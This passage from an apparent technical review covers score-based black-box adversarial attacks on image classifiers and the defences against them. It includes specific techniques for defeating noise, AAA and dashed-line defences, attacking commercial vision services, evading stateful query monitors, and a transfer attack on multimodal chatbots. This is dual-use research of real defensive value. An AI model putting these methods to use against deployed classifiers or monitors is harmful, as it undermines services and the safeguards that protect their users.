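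Attackers can respond to the noise by taking larger steps. When Qin and colleagues set both the step and the noise to 0.01, NES almost never failed on CIFAR-10. But larger steps also make the gradient estimate less accurate. On ImageNet, raising the step from 0.01 to 0.05 increased NES's failure rate from 5.1% to 22.8% and the bandit method's from 5.0% to 25.7%. Square Attack is less affected by this trade-off because it makes large changes anyway.

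Noise of 0.02 lowered ordinary accuracy from 96.6% to 93.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 74.9% to 73.0% on ImageNet. Qin and colleagues then tuned each attack against their own defence. The bandit method failed on about half of the images, but Square Attack still succeeded on 88% of the CIFAR-10 images and 90% of the ImageNet images.

More noise would strengthen the defence if the classifier could tolerate it, so Qin and colleagues trained the models further on noisy copies of the images, which let them raise the noise to 0.05. Square Attack's failure rate rose from 11.6% to 37.8% on CIFAR-10, but only from 10.1% to 14.6% on ImageNet, where accuracy fell to 71.2%. Adding the same noise to adversarially trained models worked better, raising the failure rate from 49.9% to 73.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 15.9% to 38.6% on ImageNet, though accuracy on ImageNet was then only 58.2%.

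### Noise on logits and features

A developer can also add the noise later in the computation. Boundary defence (2022) adds it to the logits, and randomized feature defence (2024) adds it to the output of an intermediate layer, usually the last one before the logits.

Logit noise shows the trade-off most plainly. The cat photograph from the first section has logits of 2.74 for "cat" and 1.83 for "lynx". If the defender adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each logit, the difference between two noisy margins has a standard deviation of 2. A proposal that lowers the true margin by 0.5 then appears to raise it 40% of the time. But the noise also puts "lynx" ahead of "cat" in 26% of queries with this photograph, including those from honest users.

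*Random Logit Scaling* (2026) avoids this by multiplying instead of adding. For each query, the defender draws one number $m$ at random, for example between 0.5 and 10, and multiplies every logit by it before applying softmax. The ratio between any two probabilities becomes

$$\frac{p'_i}{p'_j} = \left(\frac{p_i}{p_j}\right)^m.$$

A ratio above one stays above one for any positive $m$, so the ranking of the classes never changes, but the confidence can change a lot. At $m$ = 0.5 the probability of "cat" falls from 0.62 to 0.44, and at $m$ = 5 it rises to 0.99. An attacker who compares the scores of two nearly identical images mostly sees the effect of the multiplier.

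The table gives success rates from the same paper for attacks on ResNet-50 using ImageNet photographs, with an L-infinity limit of 0.05 and up to 10,000 queries.

| Defence | Accuracy lost (points) | NES | Bandit method | Square Attack | SignHunter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.3% | 99.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Input noise, 0.02 | 2.1 | 83.8% | 53.3% | 75.5% | 52.2% |
| Logit noise | 2.2 | 78.4% | 82.3% | 87.8% | 76.5% |
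| Feature noise | 0.2 | 79.6% | 67.5% | 77.5% | 58.0% |
| Scaling, 0.5 to 10 | 0 | 57.8% | 54.2% | 59.6% | 24.5% |
| Scaling, 0.5 to 1,000 | 0 | 56.9% | 27.5% | 48.5% | 21.4% |

Scaling protects better than noise in almost every column and does not reduce accuracy, but it worsens calibration. Most multipliers in these ranges exceed one, so most answers overstate the model's confidence. On CIFAR-10, the calibration error rose from 2.7% to 4.0% with the narrow range and to 4.5% with the wide one. Input noise of 0.02 also raised it to 4.5%, while logit and feature noise left it almost unchanged.

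### Averaging repeated queries

All of these defences return different scores each time someone submits the same image, so an attacker can submit it $k$ times and average the scores, a technique called expectation over transformation. Independent errors partly cancel, so averaging shrinks the noise by a factor of $\sqrt{k}$ but multiplies the number of queries by $k$. In the example where the noise was 28 times the signal, reducing the noise to the size of the signal would take about 800 repeats of each query.

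Qin and colleagues infer from another bound that averaging over $k$ repeats gives an attacker limited help, because one term in the bound doesn't shrink as $k$ grows. That term seems to come from the proof rather than the defence. With unlimited repeats, the noise cancels completely and leaves a smoothed version of the margin, which is no steeper than the original and no harder for the attacker to follow.

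The query budget is the main limit on repeating queries. With 10,000 queries in total, ten repeats per image cut Square Attack's failure rate against input noise from 30.1% to 12.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 35.3% to 17.1% on ImageNet. NES's failure rate on ImageNet rose slightly, from 76.2% to 78.1%, because each NES step already takes many queries and the repeats left it with too few steps.

Random scaling protects better against repeated queries when $k$ is small. *Random Logit Scaling* allowed Square Attack 1,000 proposals on CIFAR-10, regardless of how many queries each one took. Going from one query per proposal to ten raised the success rate from 56.8% to 82.7% against input noise of 0.01, but only from 36.3% to 42.5% against scaling with the wide range. When $m$ is large, the top probability is almost exactly 1 for any image, so the attacker learns something only when $m$ is small. With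 a range of 0.5 to 1,000, fewer than 1% of draws fall below 10, but an attacker who makes 100 repeats will usually get at least one such draw. In a further test with 100 repeats, the success rate against the wide range was 73.2%, and successful attacks took about 2,040 queries, which covers only about 20 different images at 100 queries each.

An attacker may not need averaging against scaling. The multiplier stretches every gap between logits by the same factor, so it cancels when the attacker divides one gap by another. For the cat photograph, the gap between "cat" and "lynx" is 0.33 times the gap between "cat" and "dog" at every value of $m$. This ratio reaches zero exactly when the margin does, so an attacker could try to minimise the ratio instead of the margin. The ratio is an imperfect guide, because rounding would hide it whenever $m$ is large and it also changes with the score for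 "dog". The adaptive attacks tested in *Random Logit Scaling* all rely on averaging, and none uses this ratio.

### AAA: reversing the slope

*Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proposed AAA, the first deterministic defence to work purely on the scores. Because it always returns the same scores for the same image, an attacker gains nothing by averaging repeated queries. AAA reports a margin that rises when the true margin falls.

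Reversing the margin everywhere would distort the scores badly, so AAA divides the range of margins into intervals of length $\tau$ and reverses it within each. Let $L$ be the true margin in logits. The linear version reports

$$D(L) = 2\left\lfloor \frac{L}{\tau} \right\rfloor \tau + \tau - L,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. Take $\tau$ = 6, the value that Chen and colleagues used. A true margin of 7 lies in the interval from 6 to 12, so the defence reports 12 + 6 − 7 = 11. If the attacker finds a better image with a true margin of 6.5, the defence reports 11.5. The attacker sees a rise and rejects the improvement. A worse image with a margin of 8 comes back as 10, and the attacker accepts it. The search therefore drifts toward the top of the interval, where the reported margin is lowest. Only a proposal that jumps into a lower interval gets it out, and there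 the same thing happens again.

Reversal can badly misstate confidence near a class boundary. With two classes, a true margin of 0.5 means a probability of 0.62, but the reported margin of 5.5 means 0.996. Chen and colleagues therefore adjust the logits numerically for each query instead of applying the formula directly. They take 100 small steps to bring the margin close to $D(L)$ and the top probability close to a calibrated value, which they get by dividing the original logits by a constant tuned on separate images. They can do both because the top probability also depends on the other classes, and because a large margin can change a lot with little effect on the probability. On CIFAR-10 the calibration error fell from 3.5% to 2.5%, while accuracy and running time barely changed.

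After 2,500 queries of Square Attack on CIFAR-10, with pixel changes limited to 8 brightness levels out of 255, the undefended network classified 0.1% of images correctly. Accuracy was 49.2% with input noise, 67.4% with adversarial training and 80.6% with AAA-linear. On ImageNet, with a limit of 4 levels, accuracy was 9.3% with no defence, 50.5% with input noise, 51.1% with adversarial training and 62.5% with AAA-linear.

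### Why alternating the direction works

Anyone who knows about AAA-linear can simply look for proposals that raise the reported margin. Chen and colleagues tried this themselves, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 100 queries fell from 81.4% to 57.3%. Their answer was AAA-sine, which replaces the sawtooth with a wave:

$$D(L) = L - \alpha\tau \sin\left(\frac{2\pi (L - a)}{\tau}\right),$$

where $a$ is the midpoint of the interval that contains $L$, and $\alpha$ is 0.7. The reported margin moves the wrong way in roughly the middle two-fifths of each interval and the right way elsewhere. With $\tau$ = 6, the two versions report the following values.

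| True margin | AAA-linear | AAA-sine |
|---|---|---|
| 11.9 | 6.1 | 11.5 |
| 10.3 | 7.7 | 6.2 |
| 9.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 7.7 | 10.3 | 11.8 |
| 6.1 | 11.9 | 6.5 |
| 5.9 | 0.1 | 5.5 |
| 4.3 | 1.7 | 0.2 |

An attacker who always looks for a lower reported margin stalls at a true margin of about 10.3, because AAA-sine reports small moves in either direction as increases. An attacker who always looks for a higher margin stalls at a peak in the reported margin. After 100 queries, AAA-sine kept accuracy at 78.3% against the ordinary attack and 76.4% against a search for higher margins, so Chen and colleagues concluded that it resists adaptive attackers.

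The defence does not resist an attacker who alternates between minimising and maximising the reported margin, an attack that *Random Logit Scaling* and Fu and colleagues each describe. The attacker switches direction whenever a set number of proposals in a row have failed. From a true margin of 10.3, maximising can carry the search over the peak at 7.7, and minimising can then take it to 4.3. Maximising can just as easily lead back to larger true margins, so the attacker wastes many queries. But the search no longer gets permanently stuck, and the true margin needs to cross zero only once for the attack to succeed.

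Fu and colleagues attacked RegNet-Y, an ImageNet network, with up to 2,500 queries per image. Alternating the search direction lowered the network's accuracy under Square Attack from 61.7% to 41.5% with AAA-sine, and from 79.9% to 17.5% with AAA-linear. *Random Logit Scaling* allowed 10,000 queries on CIFAR-10 and reversed direction after ten failures in a row. The attack's success rate against AAA-sine rose from 45.8% to 81.4%, while the mean number of queries per success rose from 115 to 2,946. An attacker can try reversing direction whenever a search stalls, so this attack hardly requires knowing which defence a service uses. Chen and colleagues had argued that an outsider would struggle to work that out.

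### Dashed Line Defense

Fu and colleagues blame the smoothness of AAA's curves. On any smooth stretch, one direction of search is right, and an attacker who tries both will find it. Their own defence breaks the curve into short pieces that alternate between two branches, one rising with the true margin and one falling. Let $B$ be the lower end of the interval that contains $L$. The two branches are

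$$D_{\text{high}} = B + h\tau + (1-h)(L - B), \qquad D_{\text{low}} = B + h\tau - h(L - B),$$

where $h$ is a number between 0 and 1. A fixed set of narrow stripes decides which branch applies to which margin. The main tests use $\tau$ = 6, $h$ = 0.3 and stripes 0.12 wide, which give these values:

| True margin | Branch | Reported margin |
|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | high | 8.50 |
| 6.9 | low | 7.53 |
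| 6.5 | high | 8.15 |
| 6.4 | low | 7.68 |
| 6.1 | high | 7.87 |
| 5.9 | low | 0.03 |

Suppose the search is at a margin of 7.0 and the attacker proposes an image with a margin of 6.9. The reported margin falls, so the attacker accepts the image. Every further improvement within the interval then looks worse than 7.53, on either branch, and only a jump below 6 lets the search leave it. Maximising instead works on the low branch but fails on the high one. The defence changes only the top class's score, which takes almost no computation.

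Fu and colleagues prove two results for a version that picks the branch at random, choosing the high one with probability $p$. Suppose the margin starts at $\tau$ or more and no proposal changes it by more than $\epsilon$. An ordinary search then succeeds with probability at most

$$p^{\lfloor (\tau - \epsilon)/\epsilon \rfloor},$$

even with unlimited queries. For $\tau$ = 6, $\epsilon$ = 1 and $p$ = 1/2, this is about 3%. Real attacks can take larger steps, and an image can start with a smaller margin, so the guarantee rarely carries over in full. In the RegNet-Y tests, ordinary Square Attack succeeded on 23.6% of images. The other theorem gives the least number of times, on average, that an alternating attacker must change direction. With the same values it is only two, which would delay an attacker very little.

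They don't recommend using the random version in practice. An attacker could repeat a query until it returned two different answers, and the larger one would always come from the high branch, which moves the right way. At $p$ = 1/2 this takes three queries on average, though Fu and colleagues say five.

They tested the fixed version against Square Attack with four rules for accepting proposals. The first is the usual rule. "Exploring" also accepts half of the proposals that look worse. "Annealing" accepts such proposals with a probability that falls over time and as the apparent loss grows. The fourth alternates the direction. The table gives RegNet-Y's accuracy on 1,000 photographs that it classified correctly without defences.

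| Rule | No defence | Input noise, 0.02 | AAA-sine | AAA-linear | Dashed line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 3.1% | 53.8% | 61.7% | 79.9% | 76.4% |
| Exploring | 32.4% | 56.3% | 62.1% | 76.7% | 69.4% |
| Annealing | 61.5% | 58.4% | 62.6% | 68.5% | 66.3% |
| Alternating | 6.9% | 58.2% | 41.5% | 17.5% | 77.7% |

The lowest accuracy for the dashed-line defence is 66.3%, well above the lowest for any other defence. The same was true on the other two networks tested. But this figure comes from annealing, a weak attack that left even the undefended network with 61.5% accuracy, so the defence added less than five points. Alternating works against AAA because Fu and colleagues designed it for AAA, and none of the four rules exploits the structure of the dashed-line defence to the same extent.

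An attacker who knows $\tau$ and $h$ can recover the true margin from this structure because its branches never overlap. Fu and colleagues assume that an attacker can't tell which branch a reported margin comes from. In the interval from 6 to 12, the low branch covers values from 6 to 7.8 and the high branch covers those from 7.8 to 12. A report of 8.50 must come from the high branch, so the true margin is 6 + (8.50 − 7.8)/0.7 = 7.0. A report of 7.53 must come from the low branch, so the true margin is 6 + (7.8 − 7.53)/0.3 = 6.9. This works wherever the stripes are. The formula for AAA-linear is just as easy to undo, since applying it twice gives back the original margin (11 becomes 7 again). This attack needs full-precision scores, since rounding would hide most differences between large margins. The published tests don't include it, so the dashed line's results overstate its protection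 against an attacker who knows the defence.

### Gradient Confusion Defense

The defences so far treat the margin as a single number. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, also take account of how the scores depend on the pixels. Let $f$ be the true margin in probabilities and $\tilde f$ the margin computed from the altered scores. Their Gradient Confusion Defense looks for the scores that solve

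$$\min_{\tilde y}\; \nabla f(x) \cdot \nabla \tilde f(x) \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \|\tilde y - \hat y\|_1 \le \xi,$$

where $\hat y$ is the true probability vector and $\tilde y$ the one that the interface returns. A negative objective would mean that the apparent way down leads up. The constraint limits the sum of the absolute changes to the probabilities. Javeri and colleagues set $\xi$ to 0.5, which lets a quarter of the total probability move between classes.

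For each query, the defence works as follows:

1. Compute how fast each logit changes with each pixel value.
2. Use these rates to find how the reported margin would have to depend on the logits for its gradient to oppose the true one.
3. Search numerically for a probability vector that comes as close as possible to this within the limit. On ImageNet, change only the 20 probabilities with the most effect.
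4. Rescale the vector to sum to one. If a different class now comes first, swap its probability with that of the original top class.

Steps 2 and 3 simplify by assuming that the altered scores respond to the pixels in the same way as the original scores. An attacker who compares two images also sees the difference between their step 3 solutions, which the method does not account for.

Javeri and colleagues prove two theorems about a service that answers each query with the true scores with probability $p$ and with altered scores otherwise. The first, which covers attacks that estimate gradients, bounds how large the gradient can still be after a given number of search steps. The bound gets looser as the gradients of the true and altered scores oppose each other more strongly. Like the bounds for input noise, this shows that a guarantee for the attacker weakens, but not that the attack must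 fail. The actual defence alters every answer, so $p$ is zero and the term for the true gradient disappears from the inequality.

The second theorem covers random search and does give a lower bound. If the true and apparent gradients differ by an angle $\theta$, an attacker who proposes a small random step wrongly accepts or rejects it with probability at least $\theta/180°$ minus a correction. The correction grows with the step size and the number of pixel values, so the bound may guarantee nothing for large steps like those of Square Attack.

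For ten CIFAR-10 images, the average measured angle over 100 steps of Square Attack stayed between 25 and 28 degrees, compared with 8 to 10 degrees for AAA-sine once it had settled. For ten ImageNet photographs, the averages ranged from 24.5 to 84.4 degrees. All of these are below 90 degrees, so the direction that appears to be downhill still is, and the defence doesn't achieve the reversal it aims for. By the theorem's formula, an angle of 28 degrees would mislead an attacker on only about one small step in six, and gradient attacks succeed with far worse estimates. The angles therefore seem too small to explain how well the defence performs. Sudden jumps in the reported scores from one image to the next may contribute, but Javeri and colleagues did not test this.

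The new defence, labelled "Confusion" in the table, performs strongly. The table gives the share of images on which each attack succeeded within 1,000 queries, for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and for ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, on ImageNet.

| Attack | CIFAR-10: none | Scaling | AAA-sine | Confusion | ViT: AAA-sine | ViT: confusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit, L2 | 82.7% | 4.2% | 3.3% | 0.9% | 8.2% | 3.4% |
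| Bandit, L-infinity | 98.0% | 25.1% | 38.1% | 28.1% | 22.3% | 21.9% |
| Square, L2 | 87.8% | 12.8% | 9.8% | 4.2% | 10.9% | 12.4% |
| Square, L-infinity | 99.4% | 47.3% | 43.4% | 30.7% | 26.7% | 33.8% |
| SignHunter | 99.0% | 21.1% | 32.1% | 14.5% | 15.1% | 21.4% |

On CIFAR-10, the new defence beat the older ones against every attack but one, and it cut the success rate of BruSLeAttack from 79.8% to 38.6%. On the transformer, AAA-sine beat the new defence against SignHunter and both versions of Square Attack, and random scaling did better still against the L2 version, at 10.3%. AAA-sine also did best against L-infinity Square Attack on ResNet-50. The comparison uses random scaling with a range of 0.5 to 10, although a range up to 1,000 had protected better in *Random Logit Scaling*.

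The new defence also distorts the scores most. On ImageNet the absolute changes to the probabilities summed to 0.58 on average, so 29% of the total probability moved to other classes. The average sum was 0.33 for random scaling, 0.28 for AAA-sine and 0.11 for input noise. The new defence's average exceeds the limit of 0.5, presumably because the defence rescales the scores after solving the constrained problem. Computing the rates in step 1 adds about 15% to the time per query.

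Javeri and colleagues ran two adaptive attacks on the transformer, averaging ten repeats and alternating the direction. Both build on L-infinity Square Attack.

| Defence | Averaging | Alternating | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA-sine | 21.9% | 40.5% | 40.5% |
| Random scaling | 36.2% | 23.6% | 36.2% |
| Gradient confusion | 24.0% | 30.1% | 30.1% |

They conclude that gradient confusion is the most robust of the three defences, but neither attack suits it. Gradient confusion returns the same scores every time an image is queried, so averaging ten repeats wastes nine queries out of ten. Alternating was designed for AAA's waves. Both attacks did worse than ordinary Square Attack, which succeeded on 33.8% of images, so 33.8% is the fairer figure for the worst case. An attack designed for gradient confusion could well do better.

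Most of the evidence on these defences comes from the people who proposed them, and each new paper ranks its own defence first. *Random Logit Scaling* and the gradient confusion paper share an author. AAA-sine lost less than two points of accuracy in its developers' own adaptive tests. But in tests by rival groups, with more queries and a different tactic, it lost 20 points in one case, and the attacker's success rate rose by 36 points in another.

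### Attacks that need only the label

The random scaling, AAA, dashed line and gradient confusion defences all keep the predicted label, so they have no effect on a label-only attack. Noise on inputs, logits or features sometimes changes the label, which can hinder such attacks but also reduces accuracy.

A score-guided attack can succeed on these defended models with little guidance from the scores. Against gradient confusion on CIFAR-10, 30.7% of Square Attacks succeeded, after a mean of 11 queries. Against random scaling with the wide range on ImageNet, 48.5% succeeded, after a mean of 14. By then the attacker has tried little more than the initial stripes and a few squares, and can tell that one worked from the predicted label, which the defences leave unchanged. Success with so little guidance is more common with a larger perturbation budget. When *Random Logit Scaling* doubled the L-infinity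 limit to 0.1, Square Attack succeeded on 87% of ImageNet photographs with the wide range and 94% with the narrow one.

If an attacker can't find an adversarial example for an image by luck, they can switch to a label-only method. This typically takes thousands of queries, while a score-guided attack on an undefended model takes dozens. A label-preserving defence therefore mainly increases the number of queries a patient attacker needs, which matters more if the service also limits queries or watches for suspicious sequences of them.

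Attackers can also use surrogate models to get around these defences. Chen and colleagues tested AAA-linear on CIFAR-10 against QueryNet, which trains surrogates on the target's outputs. After 2,500 queries, accuracy was 49.6% under QueryNet and 80.6% under Square Attack.

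## What deployed services reveal and what attacks on them achieve, 2018 to 2026

Nearly all the image results so far come from models that researchers ran themselves, with full access to the scores. A commercial service returns less information. When Ilyas and colleagues attacked Google Cloud Vision in 2018, it had several thousand labels and no published list of them. It returned only a few labels for each photograph, and the number varied. Each came with a "confidence score" that seemed to be neither a probability nor a logit.

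Returning scores for only some labels hardly hinders an attacker who wants any wrong label, because the original label is on the list from the start and the attacker can push its score down. A targeted attack is harder. If the photograph shows skiers and the attacker wants the label "dog", the service returns no score for "dog", so the attacker can't measure whether a change to the image brings it closer to that label.

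### Starting from the target class

Ilyas and colleagues ran the search from the other end. Their partial-score algorithm starts with a photograph of the target class and gradually turns it into the original image, while keeping the target label on the list:

1. Take a photograph that the service already gives the target label. Clip every pixel value to within $\epsilon$ of the original image, starting with $\epsilon$ = 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.
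2. Use NES to estimate how the target's score depends on the pixels.
3. Move the image in the direction that raises this score, clip it to the current limit, and query it.
4. If the target is still on the list, keep the new image and lower $\epsilon$ by a small amount, at first 0.001. If it has dropped off, try shorter steps. If even the shortest fails, return to the previous image, raise $\epsilon$ again and halve the amount by which it falls.
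5. Stop when $\epsilon$ has reached the perturbation budget and the target is the top label. Otherwise return to step 2.

The attack works even if the service returns only one label and its score, but the target must then remain the top-ranked class throughout. In tests on Inception v3 with 1,000 images, this version took a median of 49,624 queries, compared with 11,550 for NES with every score visible. Much of the difference comes from the algorithm's schedule for lowering $\epsilon$. With the published settings, going from 0.5 to 0.05 takes at least 450 rounds, or 22,500 queries at 50 per gradient estimate.

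Their label-only attack, tested on 100 images, follows the same steps but replaces the missing score with an estimate. It adds slight random noise to the image 50 times, queries each copy, and averages the target's position in the returned lists. This average can stand in for the score because noise often changes the label of an image near the target class's boundary, but not of one well inside it. Each estimate takes 50 queries, which accounts for nearly all of the 54-fold increase in the median number of queries, to 2.7 million. A label-only attack that works differently would not necessarily need so many.

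Ilyas and colleagues attacked Google Cloud Vision by using the partial-score algorithm to turn a photograph of a dog into one of skiers, with a perturbation limit of 0.1, twice the limit in their ImageNet tests. The service still labelled the result "dog" with a score of 91%, followed by "dog like mammal" at 87% and "snow" at 84%. They showed this on one photograph and gave no success rate for the service.

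### Untargeted attacks on commercial services

Guo and colleagues ran a larger test of SimBA in 2019, on 50 photographs. They counted an attack as successful if it removed Google's original top three labels from the list, and at each step they tried to lower the highest of those three scores. SimBA succeeded on about 70% of the photographs within 5,000 queries. A label-only attack succeeded on 25% with the same number of queries and perturbations no larger than SimBA's largest. With 50 photographs, the margin of error on a 70% rate is about 13 points either way, so chance can't explain the 45-point gap.

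In the published example, the service gave an unaltered photograph of camera equipment the labels "gun" at 61% and "weapon" at 53%. After the attack, these were the top two labels, both at 94%. The attack moved two existing mistakes to the top of the list, which is easier than producing an unrelated label.

*Boosting Black-Box Attack with Partially Transferred Conditional Adversarial Distribution* (2020) tested an attack with the same goal on Imagga, a tagging service that covers more than 3,000 kinds of object. The test used 20 photographs and allowed 500 queries for each.

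| Attack | Success rate | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 30% | 373 | 361 |
| Bandit method | 50% | 178 | 127 |
| SignHunter | 50% | 128 | 71 |
| Subspace Attack | 55% | 274 | 215 |
| SimBA | 70% | 155 | 96 |

The paper's own attack, which learns from four ImageNet surrogates what successful perturbations look like, outperformed all of these. The order of the others is uncertain because each photograph accounts for five percentage points, and SimBA beat SignHunter and the bandit method by only four photographs.

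An attacker with good surrogates needs far fewer queries. Cai and colleagues used BASES with 20 surrogates to attack Google Cloud Vision on 100 photographs, changing each colour value by at most 12 brightness levels. They changed the top label on 91% of the photographs with an average of 2.9 queries. TREMBA had needed eight in a similar experiment. Changing the top label is easier than removing three labels, because the service has many overlapping labels and a change from "dog" to "dog like mammal" would count as a success.

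Some attackers don't need scores because they don't need to hide their changes to the image. *Cloud-based Image Classification Service Is Not Robust To Simple Transformations* (2019) reports success rates of about 100% for simple image transformations against services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Clarifai. *Towards Query Efficient Black-box Attacks* (2018) considers attackers who may start from any image and change it visibly. Someone trying to unlock a face recognition system, for example, may have no photograph of the owner. Suya and colleagues cite an analysis of real incidents in which attackers preferred methods that need few resources and are easy to automate. A careful score-guided search is worth the effort mainly when the altered image must still look normal to a person.

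Chatbots that accept images usually answer in sentences and don't return class scores. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, used a targeted attack that transfers from surrogate models and report success rates above 90% against OpenAI's GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. They found that earlier attacks had often failed on commercial models because the perturbations lacked clear semantic detail, so the models ignored or misread them.

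### What the interfaces returned

Published attacks describe the interfaces of several deployed services. The three 2018 entries in the table below come from Ilyas and colleagues, and the entry for Aliyun, Alibaba's cloud service, comes from *Black-box Adversarial Sample Generation Based on Differential Evolution* (2020). Suya and colleagues looked up Clarifai's limit for their survey. Companies revise their interfaces, so each row describes a service only in the year given.

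| Service | Year | What a query returned |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud Vision | 2018 | up to 10 labels, with scores |
| Google Photos | 2018 | labels without scores |
| Clarifai, adult-content filter | 2018 | the probability that an image is unsafe |
| Aliyun Image Recognition | 2020 | up to 5 labels, with scores |
| Imagga | 2020 | a list of labels, with scores |
| Clarifai, other models | 2023 | scores for up to 200 classes |

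Short lists of scores suit ordinary users. Google's service draws on tens of thousands of labels, and Suya and colleagues point out that only an attacker would have much use for a score for each one.

A service can also round its scores. Google's demonstration page showed whole percentages, though Guo and colleagues describe the scores that programs receive as continuous. Rounding to whole percentages would badly hamper SimBA, whose average successful attack on ResNet-50 took about 400 accepted steps. A falling score could then drop at most 100 times, so at least three in four of those steps would show no improvement, and SimBA would discard them. Square Attack should suffer less, because it changed the label of half the images on the same network within 11 queries, so its accepted steps must often have changed the scores by several percentage points.

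### Why a label-only attack beat one that saw a score

Most of the services in the table return a few top scores, but Suya and colleagues surveyed 164 attacks and found only one designed for this case, the partial-score algorithm of 2018. Their survey lists 22 label-only attacks that need neither a surrogate nor extra data.

Their attack for this case adapts Square Attack. In targeted tests with up to 100,000 queries, it mostly performed worse than SignFlip, a label-only attack that keeps the target label as the top prediction.

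The likely reason is that the visible score doesn't show the attacker how much closer the image can move to the original before it loses the target label. While the target is in first place, its score shows only how confident the classifier is in that class. The runner-up's score would help, since it would give the margin between the two classes, but the interface hides it. A label-only attack tests directly whether the image can move closer, by trying a closer image and checking its label.

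A good attack should be able to use both kinds of information. Suya and colleagues made preliminary attempts to combine them and found it difficult. There is plenty of room for improvement, because at 10,000 queries the best label-only attack succeeded about 20% of the time, while attacks that see every score almost always succeeded.

SimBA's clear win over a label-only attack on Google Cloud Vision is consistent with this result because the SimBA attack was untargeted. The scores of the original labels directly measure progress in an untargeted attack, and the service keeps returning them until the attack has nearly succeeded. A short list therefore protects much better against targeted attacks than against untargeted ones.

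### From the image file to the model

*Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019) describes a service as three stages: preprocessing, the neural network, and postprocessing of its output. Experiments in earlier attack papers typically fed numerical inputs directly to the network, without preprocessing.

In *Distributed Black-box Attack against Image Classification Cloud Services* (2022, revised 2025), Wu, Rowlands and Wahlstrom examined what this omission hides. Instead of testing a commercial product, they built their own service, DeepAPI, which ran standard ImageNet classifiers on Microsoft's Azure cloud. This let them attack the same models locally and online, but they could not measure the effect of any extra protection that a company might add.

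A deployed service receives an image file, which usually stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. With the settings of Ilyas and colleagues, NES shifts each value by about a quarter of a step. Rounding would leave roughly 95% of the values unchanged, so the attacker has to use larger probes. JPEG compression also discards fine detail, which can damage the adversarial perturbation itself. Guo and colleagues' example on Google Cloud Vision has the file extension of BMP, a format that normally avoids such losses.

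An image file also can't store pixel values outside the valid range. Some attacks on local models ignore this limit, including the early single-pixel experiments that worked only with out-of-range colours.

Resizing matters more for large photographs. Suppose a service shrinks a 1,000 by 1,000 pixel photograph to 224 by 224 and computes each new pixel from the four nearest old ones. It then reads at most 200,704 of the million original pixels. Changing the other 80% has no effect, so an attack that tests one pixel at a time wastes its queries on them.

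Wu and colleagues attacked 1,000 photographs, one from each ImageNet class, with an L-infinity limit of 0.05 and up to 1,000 queries each:

- SimBA succeeded on about 5% of images both locally and online.
- Square Attack succeeded less often online and needed more queries. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the larger search space before resizing.
- The bandit method's success rate fell significantly, because the gradient is zero at every pixel that the resizing skips.

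SimBA's result shows little about the service because the limits had already severely weakened the attack. SimBA uses about 1.45 queries per direction, so with 1,000 queries it can test changes to about 690 colour values. Changing all of them by 0.05 gives an L2 distance of only 1.3, a third of the average length of SimBA's successful perturbations on ResNet-50.

### Price and time

Wu and colleagues estimate that a cloud service costs about $1 per 1,000 queries and takes 0.5 to 2 seconds per query. Google charged $1.50 per 1,000 queries in 2019, and Aliyun charged about $0.30 per 1,000 in 2020, after 5,000 free queries. The table applies Wu and colleagues' figures to query counts from earlier tests, assuming that the attacker sends one query at a time.

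| Attack | Queries | Price in dollars | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack, untargeted, ResNet-50 (mean) | 73 | 0.07 | 37 seconds to 2.4 minutes |
| SimBA, Google Cloud Vision (budget) | 5,000 | 5 | 42 minutes to 2.8 hours |
| NES, targeted, all scores (median) | 11,550 | 12 | 1.6 to 6.4 hours |
| Partial-score algorithm, top score (median) | 49,624 | 50 | 7 to 28 hours |
| Label-only attack of 2018 (median) | 2.7 million | 2,700 | 16 to 63 days |

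The price and delay of queries would not stop most score-guided attacks on a single image. They matter more to an attacker who needs thousands of adversarial images, or who sees only labels and uses an inefficient method.

Attackers can also shorten the delay. Cloud services spread incoming queries over several machines, so Wu and colleagues could cut the total time about fivefold by working on many images at once. Success rates and query counts hardly changed.

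Long running times also limit researchers. Wu and colleagues spent 120 hours on experiments with 100 images and estimated that 1,000 images could take more than 50 days. This helps explain why tests on commercial services use so few photographs.

### Watching for near-duplicate queries

A score-guided search is conspicuous because it may send thousands of similar queries about the same photograph. With an L-infinity limit of 0.05, no two of these queries differ by more than 0.1 in any colour value. A service can use a stateful defence, which stores recent queries and raises an alarm when a new one looks like a slight variation of an old one. Unlike defences that alter the scores, a stateful defence leaves them accurate.

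Ali, Azad and colleagues, in *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, trace the idea to a detector from 2020. Blacklight (2022) and two other systems improved on it, but in 2023 an adaptive attack broke all of them. Three newer monitors claim to resist that attack:

- GWAD looks at how the queries change. It compares each change with the one before, collects the similarities in a histogram, and uses a trained classifier to recognise the patterns that attacks produce. It works best with a history of 256 queries.
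- QPA computes a fingerprint for each image that changes little when the image changes little. It links similar queries into graphs, and a classifier decides whether a graph looks like an attack. It rejects the queries it flags.
- AdvQDet converts each image into an embedding, using an encoder trained to give an image and its altered copies similar embeddings. If a new query is too similar to a stored one, AdvQDet returns the stored query's prediction, so the attacker learns nothing new.

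Ali and colleagues first ran ordinary Square Attack with an L-infinity limit of 0.05. GWAD flagged only 0.7% of the queries on CIFAR-10, even with a full history, and the attack succeeded on 99.8% of images. GWAD's developers had not tested it under this kind of limit.

The detector QPA flagged 98.1% of Square Attack's queries on ImageNet, but the attack still succeeded on 32.5% of images. Even when a detector flags most queries, the first detection can come too late. QPA's developers report that it takes an average of 17.8 queries to detect Square Attack, and in Andriushchenko and colleagues' tests, half of the attacks on an undefended ResNet-50 had succeeded within 11 queries.

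The AdvQDet monitor detects an attack after about three queries. The ordinary Square Attack succeeded against it on 4.5% of images, always with the first query, when the monitor has no earlier queries to compare it with. Against the 2023 adaptive attack, AdvQDet flagged all but the first three of 700 queries, and no attack succeeded.

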